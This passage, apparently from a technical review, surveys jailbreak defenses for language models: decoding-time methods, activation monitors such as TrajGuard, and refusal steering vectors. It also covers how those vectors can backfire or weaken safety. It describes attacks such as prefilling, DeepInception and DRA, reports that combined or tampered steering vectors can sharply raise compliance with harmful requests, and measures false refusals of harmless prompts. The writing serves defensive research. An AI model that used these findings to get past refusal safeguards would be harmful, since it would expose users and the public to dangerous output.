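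| All others | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Either model alone would most likely begin with "Sure", but the combination favors "I". An α of 1 would reproduce the expert's probabilities, while an α of 3 moves the original model's probabilities three times as far as fine-tuning did, in the same direction. Like steering, SafeDecoding scales a difference and adds it, but it works on output probabilities rather than activations and needs a second model.

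After two tokens, the original model continues alone. Applying the rule throughout would slow the model down and could make its answers overly cautious. With the two-token limit, generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna-7B, and the helpfulness score on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The expert alone scored 3.46.

On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding cut the attack success rate from 100% to 4% for GCG, from 88% to 4% for PAIR, and from 100% to 0% for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested layers of fiction. Xu and colleagues measured these rates by checking for refusal phrases, which overstates how well a defense works if it controls only the opening words. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused and then complied. On Guanaco-7B, DeepInception's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4 still rated the answers 2.54 for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, down from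 4.34.

SafeDecoding did much worse in a later test with a better judge. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own experts for two newer models and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Across seven attacks, SafeDecoding lowered the average success rate only from 69% to 67% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 81% on Mistral-7B. The researchers were promoting a rival defense, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap from the earlier results.

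### A small safe model as a second opinion

SafeDecoding is also weak against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. By the time the defense acts, the reply already begins by complying. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) therefore uses a small second model throughout the answer. This model is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning.

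In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single pass, normally to speed up generation. Here, the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepts also serves as a warning signal. The two models mostly agree on harmless prompts, but on a jailbreak the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies.

The defense recalculates this share after every block of tokens. While agreement is high, it combines the two models with SafeDecoding's formula but gives the small model little weight (α = 0.3 for the Llama-2 models). When agreement falls below a threshold, it raises α to 0.8 and also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly. It never stops the answer, and it can switch back if agreement rises again.

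The table shows success rates for prefilled openings of 20 tokens, with Qwen-max as judge, and scores on GSM8K's math problems.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | SafeDecoding | Speculative defense | GSM8K, no defense | GSM8K, speculative defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

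On Llama-2-7B, false refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, compared with 28.4% under SafeDecoding. Generation was also 8% to 29% faster than with no defense. However, mixing in a much weaker model lowered math scores. The small model must also use the same token vocabulary as the large one. On Vicuna, the method was slightly worse than SafeDecoding against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the different conversational styles of Vicuna and TinyLlama.

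### Probing for a disclaimer

Jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal or unethical. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still detects the harm while it writes. Their defense, SafeProbing, tests for this before the answer is complete.

At a random 20% of the tokens, the defense takes the text so far and appends "Note that this is". It then measures how strongly a copy of the model expects the next words to be "illegal and unethical". With d₁ to d_n for the tokens of that phrase, the score is their average loss:

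L = −(1/n) Σ log p(d_i | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", earlier d's)

A low loss L means the phrase is a likely continuation of the answer. If L falls below 2, the defense stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for each token of the phrase. The user never sees the appended words, and the original model writes the answer without any change to its activations or probabilities. SafeProbing bases its decision on token probabilities instead of reading activations directly.

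The copy is lightly fine-tuned, mostly on 600 answers labeled harmful or harmless, to separate the two groups more clearly. This tuning isn't essential, since on three attacks against Qwen2.5-7B the defense blocked or avoided harmful answers 90.3% of the time with the original model doing the scoring, compared with 93.1% with the tuned copy.

In one published example, the model explained how to commit identity theft. The score was 4.37 after a general introduction and fell to 0.16 once the answer described a concrete method. It rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes, so checking only at the end would have missed this answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM's disguised requests succeeded 67% of the time when SafeProbing checked only the finished answer and 12% of the time when it checked while the answer was being written.

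| Model | Average attack success, no defense | SafeProbing | XSTest's harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 4.9% | 18 of 250 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 1.8% | 11 of 250 |

These averages cover seven attacks, each applied to the 520 AdvBench requests. Asking the model whether its finished answer was harmful did nearly as well on Mistral, where it let through 6.4%, but it let through 19.9% on Qwen.

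In smaller tests on other models, SafeProbing often failed to stop DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. DRA succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B. Checking 20% of the tokens made answers take 48% longer. Checking 5% cut that to 12% but raised the ReNeLLM attack's success rate on Qwen by about six percentage points.

### TrajGuard: following the activations

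TrajGuard does read activations, at eight layers and after every token. Liu and colleagues first map two regions in each layer, using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. They build both from prompts because models refuse many harmful requests, which leaves too few harmful answers to learn from. They reduce the activations to 64 dimensions and record each group's average and spread. For a new activation h, the risk score is

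r = d_harmless(h) − d_harmful(h)

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h is from a group's average relative to how much the group varies in that direction. A positive r means the activation fits the harmful group better.

Single tokens give noisy scores, so the defense averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers. It feeds the result r̄ into a running score:

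p_t = 0.2 r̄_t + 0.8 p_(t−1)

Suppose the threshold is 3 and r̄ jumps to 5 and stays there. Starting from zero, the running score is 1.0 after one token, 1.8 after two and 3.4 after five. If r̄ is high for only one token, the score reaches 1.0 and then falls.

When the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and calls a judge. By default, the judge is the same model with a different system prompt. It reads the prompt and the partial answer and replies "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", TrajGuard ends generation. Otherwise, it resets the running score to zero and the model continues.

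The main test applied 12 attacks to 100 requests from HarmBench. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, read only the prompts.

| Model | Average attack success, no defense | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard | DeepInception, Qwen3Guard | DeepInception, TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% | 35% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% | 35% | 19% |
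| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% | 33% | 16% |

Waiting for the answer helped most on requests hidden in fiction or code, which fits the argument for waiting. But a good prompt filter did almost as well on average, and slightly better on Mistral. Cipher attacks still succeeded 10% to 19% of the time with TrajGuard. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, the average attack success rate was 5% (the paper's appendix gives 0.05%, apparently a fraction mislabeled as a percentage).

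TrajGuard's clearer advantage over the filter is that it causes fewer false alarms. On Vicuna, it raised the refusal rate for XSTest's harmless prompts by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for Qwen3Guard. Vicuna already refused 37% of these prompts without either defense, so the abstract's claim of a false positive rate below 1.5% describes only the increase. TrajGuard added a delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token.

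Most of this precision comes from the judge. With the activation monitor alone, false positives rose by 18.4 points. With no monitor and a judge reading the text every 40 tokens, they rose by 1.0 point, the same as with the full system, but the added delay per answer was 750 milliseconds instead of 190. The full system thus uses the activations mainly to decide when to call the judge. On ordinary Alpaca instructions, it called the judge about six times per 100 prompts.

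### One decision per prompt or one per token

A defense that checks every token can catch an answer that turns harmful late, but it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a harmless answer undergoes 100 checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Checks within one answer are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works for one check per prompt may still raise too many false alarms when applied at every token.

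Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off on Vicuna. When a single high score was enough to trigger the judge, false positives rose by 8.9 points and 2% of attacks succeeded. When three high scores in a row were required, false positives rose by 1.5 points and 5% of attacks succeeded. With five in a row, false positives rose by 0.8 points and 10% of attacks succeeded.

Steering creates another problem because it changes the text that the detector scores next. Bosco and Srinivasan score each prompt only once for this reason. The tokens after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that decided again at each token would keep triggering and push every generation toward refusal. A single decision avoids this loop, but it can't be corrected later if it misses a harmful prompt or flags a harmless one.

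The defenses in this section avoid the loop in other ways. SafeDecoding acts on only two tokens, and SafeProbing ends the answer at the first alarm, so neither can trigger repeatedly. With SafeProbing, however, the user loses the whole answer to a single false alarm. TrajGuard resets its score after a false alarm. The speculative defense keeps intervening, but it shifts the output toward that of a model that still answers harmless questions, whereas a refusal vector pushes toward refusal whatever the question. None of the four adds a steering vector partway through an answer, so their results do not show whether doing so would work.

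### What the user has already read

Many chat products display each word as the model produces it, so if a defense acts only after signs of harm appear in the answer, the user will already have seen part of the answer.

TrajGuard typically intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, roughly 15 to 25 English words, and after about 86 tokens for DeepInception. In a published example on Llama-2-7B, the user had by then seen only an agreeable opening that announced a tutorial on manipulating people. Eighty-six tokens could include the first step or two of harmful instructions. The attack success rates probably miss such leaks, because they count only answers that GPT-4o gave the maximum harm score of 5, which a fragment will rarely receive.

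By design, SafeProbing can react only after the model has written some harmful content. In the identity-theft example, the first score below the threshold came after a passage on how criminals collect personal details, and in an example about hacking a database, after the first step of the instructions. Checking at random adds to the delay. The average gap between checks is five tokens when 20% of tokens are checked and 20 tokens when 5% are.

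SafeDecoding acts from the first token, so the user sees nothing harmful before it intervenes, but it can't intervene if the model complies later. The speculative defense can intervene later, though it doesn't retract what the model has already written.

A product could instead hold back the most recent tokens until the defense has had time to react. A buffer of about 33 tokens would hide the text generated before a typical TrajGuard intervention, and the average DeepInception case would need about 86. Every user would wait longer for the first words, including the great majority whose answers never trigger an alarm.

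## Why the same vector helps on some prompts and backfires on others

Adding a vector moves every prompt's activation equally far toward refusal at the layer where the defender adds it, but the effect on the answer varies. Later layers can amplify the push on one prompt, cancel it on another and reverse it on a third. The worked example of always-on steering left out this variation between prompts.

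### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this effect with multiple-choice questions. In each question, one option y⁺ shows the behavior that the vector is meant to produce and the other option y⁻ does not. The model gives each option a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. The difference

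m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

is positive when the model prefers the option that shows the behavior. The researchers steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting values of m. The slope of this line is the steerability, the change in behavior per unit of steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector backfires.

An average can hide the prompts on which a vector backfires. If a vector raises m by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on the other three, the average gain is (7 × 2 − 3 × 1)/10 = 1.1, which looks like a success. Attack success rates have the same problem. If steering reduces successful jailbreaks from 40 to 25 out of 100, it may have stopped 15 attacks and let through no new ones, or it may have stopped 25 and let through 10 that the unsteered model refused.

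A little calculus shows how one vector can have opposite effects. For a small strength λ,

m(h + λv) ≈ m(h) + λ v·∇m(h)

where the gradient ∇m(h) is the direction in which m rises fastest from the activation h. The steerability is therefore about v·∇m(h). The vector v is the same for every prompt, but the gradient depends on h, because the later layers are nonlinear. Where the two point more than 90 degrees apart, steering lowers m.

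### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The datasets were mostly questions written by a language model about personality, opinions and attitudes to AI. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them the vector shifted the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. A vector with no consistent effect would also produce a share near 50%, so some of these behaviors were effectively unsteerable.

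Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some behaviors were easier to steer when the desired option was A and others when it was B, even though the researchers had randomized the letters, which should have kept the vector from favoring either one. Many behaviors were also easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". For many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

How well steering worked depended more on the behavior than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama tended to be easy to steer on Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

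Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another, changing the system prompt or adding a sentence to the user's message. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly on Qwen. They transferred slightly better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. A jailbreak defense typically takes its vector from plain requests that the model refuses and applies it to disguised ones that the model answers, so its vector may transfer less well.

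Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a ready-made answer. Vectors made from the same questions in different formats often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format clearly steered better than the others.

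### Aligned and scattered differences

Both studies used Panickssery and colleagues' method, which computes a steering vector by averaging the activation differences between paired answers. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. They measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector.

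Their second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two classes of activations. With P⁺ and P⁻ for the projections of the two classes onto that direction, they calculate

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

This is the gap between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. The table compares two invented sets of four differences. To keep the arithmetic simple, all activations with the undesired answer are at (0, 0).

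| | Aligned set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0), (1, 0) | (5, 3), (5, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3) |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| d′ | 4.0 | 0.94 |

Both sets produce the same steering vector, (2, 0). In the aligned set, it approximates every difference reasonably well. In the scattered set, two of the four differences have a negative first coordinate, so adding the vector pushes those prompts away from the desired answer. A defender who keeps only the average can't tell which kind of set it came from.

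Collecting more data does not solve this. With 200 to 500 samples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector each time they drew a new set, so a vector can be stable across sets and still steer unreliably. Small sets have a separate problem: vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied widely. *AdaSteer* derived its directions from groups about this small, which was a reason to check how much the directions depended on the choice of prompts.

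Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines both predictors in more detail. It confirms the link between separation and reliability using two other directions, each computed to separate the classes as well as possible. It also illustrates how two classes can overlap along the steering direction while a linear classifier still separates them well along another. A linear classifier can therefore detect a behavior that the difference of averages steers poorly. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple an intervention for many behaviors.

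### How much of this applies to refusal

Neither Tan et al. nor Braun et al. used a dataset that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and both studies scored a single answer token rather than a full reply. Their figures therefore don't measure how often a refusal vector fails.

Refusal is probably easier to steer than most of these behaviors, since Arditi and colleagues could cause and prevent it in every model they tested. But refusal vectors sometimes backfire. Panickssery and colleagues' vector did so when the system prompt already included an instruction to refuse, and Bosco and Srinivasan's did so against role play on Mistral-7B. Those results are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how many individual prompts each vector backfired on.

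Of the two predictors, the separation d′ is more useful for refusal because it doesn't depend on pairing. Average cosine similarity requires matched pairs, but a refusal direction is usually found by comparing a group of harmful prompts with an unrelated group of harmless ones, and pairing them at random would make the cosines partly arbitrary. A defender should calculate d′ for jailbroken prompts as well as plain ones, since a direction that works well on plain requests may still separate jailbreaks poorly.

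### Vectors for other behaviors also change refusal

A company may use steering vectors for reasons unrelated to safety, such as controlling a model's tone or output format. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested how such vectors affect jailbreaks. They steered six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and awareness of being an AI. They sent the steered models the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, alone and with two simple jailbreak templates. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

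Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak template, the change was typically under 15 points. The direction of the effect was hard to guess from the trait's name. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but vectors for opposition to LGBTQ rights and for willingness to coordinate with other AIs made them less successful.

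Li and colleagues explain this by overlap with the refusal direction. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, adding a vector v at strength α changes the refusal score by

α r̂·v = α|v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Suppose that v has length 10, α is 1.5 and the cosine is −0.25. The score then falls by 3.75. In the worked example, a plain harmful request would drop from 8 to 4.25, below the threshold of 5, and the model would answer it. A fairly small overlap can matter if the push is strong.

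On five of the six models, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction correlated strongly with the vector's effect on prefix injection, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship. On harmless requests, vectors that opposed the refusal direction reduced false refusals, and vectors aligned with it increased them.

The causal test gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along r̂ before adding the vector. This shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, much less than expected if the overlap explained the whole effect. On Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. The overlap may also partly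 track some other property of the vectors that does more to raise attack success.

### Compliance and JSON vectors

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that a developer might deploy. One makes the model more willing to answer, and the other makes it produce JSON, a structured text format that software can read. The researchers computed both without harmful prompts, then tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B using HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers.

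The vectors had their intended effects. On Llama-3, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless instructions from 2% to zero, but it also raised the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. This increase is not surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is a better test of unintended effects. On Llama-2, it increased valid JSON output from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from zero to 11.5%.

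Steering also helped attackers who could only send prompts and read replies. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2. CoP is an automated attack that combines several persuasion methods, and TAP extends PAIR with a branching search over many candidate prompts.

| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
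| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The CoP results are the most reliable. With only 50 requests, the JSON vector's effect on PAIR amounts to two additional successes.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the first few words of the answer. Both vectors changed the model's word probabilities most at the start, where a refusal would normally begin. If an answer opens with a JSON bracket instead of the usual apology, the model tends to continue in the same way. They also found that steering moved the activations of many harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones. This evidence is weaker because they drew the boundary between the two regions on a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances.

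In a preliminary test, adding harmful prompts to the data used to make the compliance vector reduced the damage, so the developer can address part of the problem at that stage.

### Random vectors

Vectors that have almost no overlap with the refusal direction also weaken safety, so overlap can't be the only cause. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered several families of open models in random directions. The models refused every harmful request in the test before steering, but gave harmful answers 1% to 13% of the time when steered, depending on the model and the request.

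The largest test applied 1,000 random vectors to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. On average, 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 3.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's were harmful. An automatic judge counted incoherent text as safe, and when people checked 100 of the answers it had labeled harmful, they agreed on 94. Llama's vectors were strong, at three-quarters the length of a typical activation, but its MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point, so a standard ability test would not have revealed the safety problem.

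In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. On Llama, SAE features for harmless concepts caused harmful answers about as often as random vectors did, and the 30 most damaging features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with how the model forms a refusal, especially in the early and middle layers. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results if overlap with the refusal direction causes some of the damage and general disruption causes the rest.

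These numbers also depend on how the models responded before steering. Here, the models had refused every request, so steering could only lower the refusal rate. Ball and colleagues started with jailbreaks that had all succeeded, so their random vectors could only reduce the success rate. Random disruption can therefore look harmful or protective depending on which prompts the researchers select. A fair test needs both requests that the model refuses and jailbreaks that it answers.

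Individual vectors were also unpredictable. Of 1,000 SAE features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but the worst succeeded on only 35, and a feature's success on one category of harm was a poor predictor of its success on another. When the researchers deliberately combined vectors chosen for their harmful effects, the compliance rate on unseen requests reached 63% on Falcon3-7B. An attacker would need control over the steering vector to do this, but the result shows that individually weak effects can reinforce one another.

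### What to check before stacking vectors

A developer who adds a refusal vector to a model may already be steering it for format or tone. If all the vectors act at the same layer, the refusal score changes by

Σ α_i r̂·v_i

Suppose a format vector lowers the score by 2 and a tone vector lowers it by 1.5. A plain harmful request that starts at 8 stays above the refusal threshold of 5 with either vector alone, so each vector passes when tested separately. Together they lower the score to 4.5, and the model answers. Adding a refusal vector that raises the score by 3 makes the model refuse this request again, but the net change from all three vectors is still −0.5, so the model is slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it was without steering.

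The developer can use this sum to rule out bad combinations quickly, but a combination that passes may still do damage. Removing the overlap left most of the damage in place in Li and colleagues' tests, and the harmful SAE features had hardly any overlap to begin with. The developer should also calculate the length of the combined vector, since several moderate vectors pointing in similar directions can add up to one large enough to garble the text.

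Any detector needs recalibrating as well. If a detector scores an activation as w·h, a vector v added at or before its layer changes the score to

w·h + αw·v

The detector's threshold suited the unsteered model. Once another vector shifts the activations, the detector can miss jailbreaks or flag harmless prompts. Methods that vary steering strength with the prompt have the same weakness, because they compute the strength from the shifted activations.

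The decisive test is to run the complete combination of vectors on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, using the strengths and system prompts intended for users. The developer should compare the answers to each prompt with and without steering and count the changes in each direction, not just the net change. Leaving out one vector at a time then helps identify which one caused a failure.

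Safety tests of a steered model need more than a handful of harmful requests. If a combination of vector, layer and strength breaks 5% of refusals, a test with ten independent requests will miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while one with 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes, and including automated attacks on the steered model.

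*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that vectors built from tampered training examples can behave almost normally on harmless prompts while making jailbreaks much more successful. A developer who downloads a vector should therefore test it on harmful prompts too, and preferably rebuild it from inspected examples.

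## What steering costs in helpfulness and ability

A defense that stops jailbreaks can also make a model worse for other users. The model may refuse harmless requests, give wrong answers, write worse text or take longer to respond. Researchers usually measure each of these problems with a different kind of test, and each kind misses something.

| Cost | Usual test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
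| Refusal of harmless requests | XSTest, OR-Bench and other sets of prompts that sound dangerous | False refusals on subjects that don't sound dangerous; broken answers, which often count as help |
| Wrong answers | MMLU and GSM8K | False refusals of sensitive questions, which these tests rarely contain |
| Worse or broken text | AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions on which a judge model compares the steered answer with the original model's | Loss of one particular skill, such as math |
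| Computing time | Time per token or per answer | Delays when a server handles many users at once |

Steering doesn't necessarily reduce helpfulness and ability together. O'Brien and colleagues' SAE clamping lowered math scores without causing any refusals on the math problems. AttentionSwitch increased false refusals on XSTest but hardly changed most models' MMLU scores.

### PatchBench: testing around a known failure

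Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench from requests that a particular model had answered, since requests it already refuses need no repair. For each of eight models, a judge model compared pairs of unsafe answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these comparisons to rank the answers, much as chess ratings rank players. They read each model's top 200 answers and kept the 50 that gave the clearest practical help. Of the resulting 400 failures, 38.5% concern weapons, 36% computer attacks and 25.5% other crimes, fraud and abuse.

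Another language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 neighbors for each failure:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitalization or spelling
- five harmless prompts with the same structure
- five harmless prompts with the same key words

In one published failure, a model answered a question about making a pistol fire silently with common tools. A harmless question with the same structure might be how to make a bicycle run silently with common tools, and one with the same words might be why some countries restrict pistol silencers.

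With a good repair, the model refuses the original request and its 19 variants but still answers the ten harmless neighbors. PatchBench reports a separate percentage for each.

### Four defenses on four models

Canesse and colleagues compared always-on steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. They tuned each method on separate prompts of the same kinds, balancing refusals of harmful prompts against answers to harmless ones. They used WildGuard to identify refusals. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU.

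| Model and defense | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 40.1% | 98.6% | 66.5% |
| Always-on steering | 95.6% | 66.8% | 45.7% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | 64.0% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 32.2% | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| Always-on steering | 89.9% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | 60.8% |
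| AdaSteer | 77.2% | 96.0% | 50.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 95.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Always-on steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Always-on steering | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
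| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |

Even without a defense, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, although each group of prompts started from a request that the model had answered. Many of these failures to refuse are evidently narrow, and rewording the request is sometimes enough to make the model refuse.

Always-on steering reduced answers to harmless prompts the most. With it, Gemma answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbors. The average of Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts and its answer rate on harmless ones was 57.8% with always-on steering, slightly worse than the 58.5% without any defense. With AdaSteer, Gemma refused just as many harmful prompts and answered three times as many harmless ones.

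AlphaSteer had the best balance on Qwen and Llama, and AdaSteer did on Mistral and Gemma. On Llama, every method made the model refuse at least a quarter of the harmless neighbors.

The kind of false refusal also varied by method and model. With AlphaSteer, Llama's false refusals were mostly of prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and seldom of those that shared only its words. AdaSteer made Llama refuse many more prompts of the second kind. CAST's false refusals were mainly over structure on Llama but over words on Gemma. A defender who tests only for refusals over trigger words would therefore miss many of the false refusals on Llama.

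### Why MMLU can miss false refusals

CAST made both models answer fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a side effect that is almost invisible when measured by MMLU alone. Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but its answer rate on these prompts fell by 26.3 points. For Gemma, the drops were 0.52 and 22.0 points.

In this study, CAST and always-on steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength, so the main difference was CAST's gate. On Llama, the gate prevented nearly all of the loss on MMLU but only about half of the loss on harmless neighbors. This is probably because exam questions rarely resemble the harmful prompts used to build the gate, so it mostly stays closed and the model answers as usual. Harmless questions about weapons or hacking resemble those prompts much more closely.

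The usual way of scoring MMLU also hides refusals. Researchers often compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and count the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model gets a score even if it would have refused to answer in a conversation.

### AlphaSteer did worse than its developers reported

AlphaSteer's null-space constraint should leave harmless prompts almost unchanged, yet the method cost Mistral 10.3 points on MMLU and Gemma 10.2. Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss of ability. They averaged the results from XSTest, AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, into one utility score:

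| Model | No defense | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8 | 62.4 |

The two studies share only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and they roughly agree on how steering affects its ability. Both used a strength of 0.5, and Canesse and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points on MMLU. (They list all their AlphaSteer strengths as negative numbers, presumably because their code reverses the sign of the vector.) The ten-point losses occurred on models that Sheng and colleagues had not tested. Small size alone probably doesn't explain those losses, since Sheng and colleagues also tested Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, whose GSM8K scores fell by only two points.

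Steering strength may explain part of the loss on Mistral. The strength λ sets the push on a typical harmful prompt as a multiple of the model's own refusal vector. Canesse and colleagues chose 1.3 for Mistral, 2.6 times the value for Llama. Any small push on harmless prompts grows in proportion to λ. But Gemma lost as much at a strength of 0.15, so strength can't be the whole explanation.

The fitting data and the size of the assumed null space also affect helpfulness and ability. With about 14,000 harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues' steered Llama answered 91.2% of XSTest and solved 46% of the MATH problems. With 3,000 prompts, these figures fell to 58% and 37%. With the full set, treating the smallest 99% of the eigenvalues as zero, rather than the smallest 60%, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84% to 33%. Canesse and colleagues took harmless prompts from the same two general collections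 but left out Sheng and colleagues' math problems. MMLU questions, which they presented after five solved examples, also look quite different from everyday instructions.

Tuning is another likely cause. Canesse and colleagues selected settings by which prompts the model refused or answered, so they didn't penalize settings that led to wrong answers. They also steered the middle half of the layers in every model, whereas Sheng and colleagues chose layers separately for each model, looking for those where AlphaSteer changed the activations much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Sheng and colleagues' results may show how the method performs with careful tuning, while the PatchBench results may show how it performs when a defender applies a common recipe to several models.

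Sheng and colleagues used only 100 problems from each math set. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about four points, so a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't plausibly explain a ten-point loss.

The PatchBench version of AdaSteer may also differ from the original. Its formula for the refusal strength on Llama-3.1-8B has an intercept of 106.3, compared with −1.2 in *AdaSteer*. The two versions may scale their vectors differently, but they are clearly not interchangeable, so a poor result for one may not hold for the other.

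### Math questions reveal other failures

In their work on ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues tested several rival methods on ordinary tasks. One was SafeSwitch, which uses a classifier on the model's internal states to decide when to encourage refusal.

| Model and defense | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 93.6% | 50.0% | 74.6% | 31.8% |
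| CAST | 87.6% | 37.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| AdaSteer | 94.4% | 50.0% | 71.8% | 31.2% |
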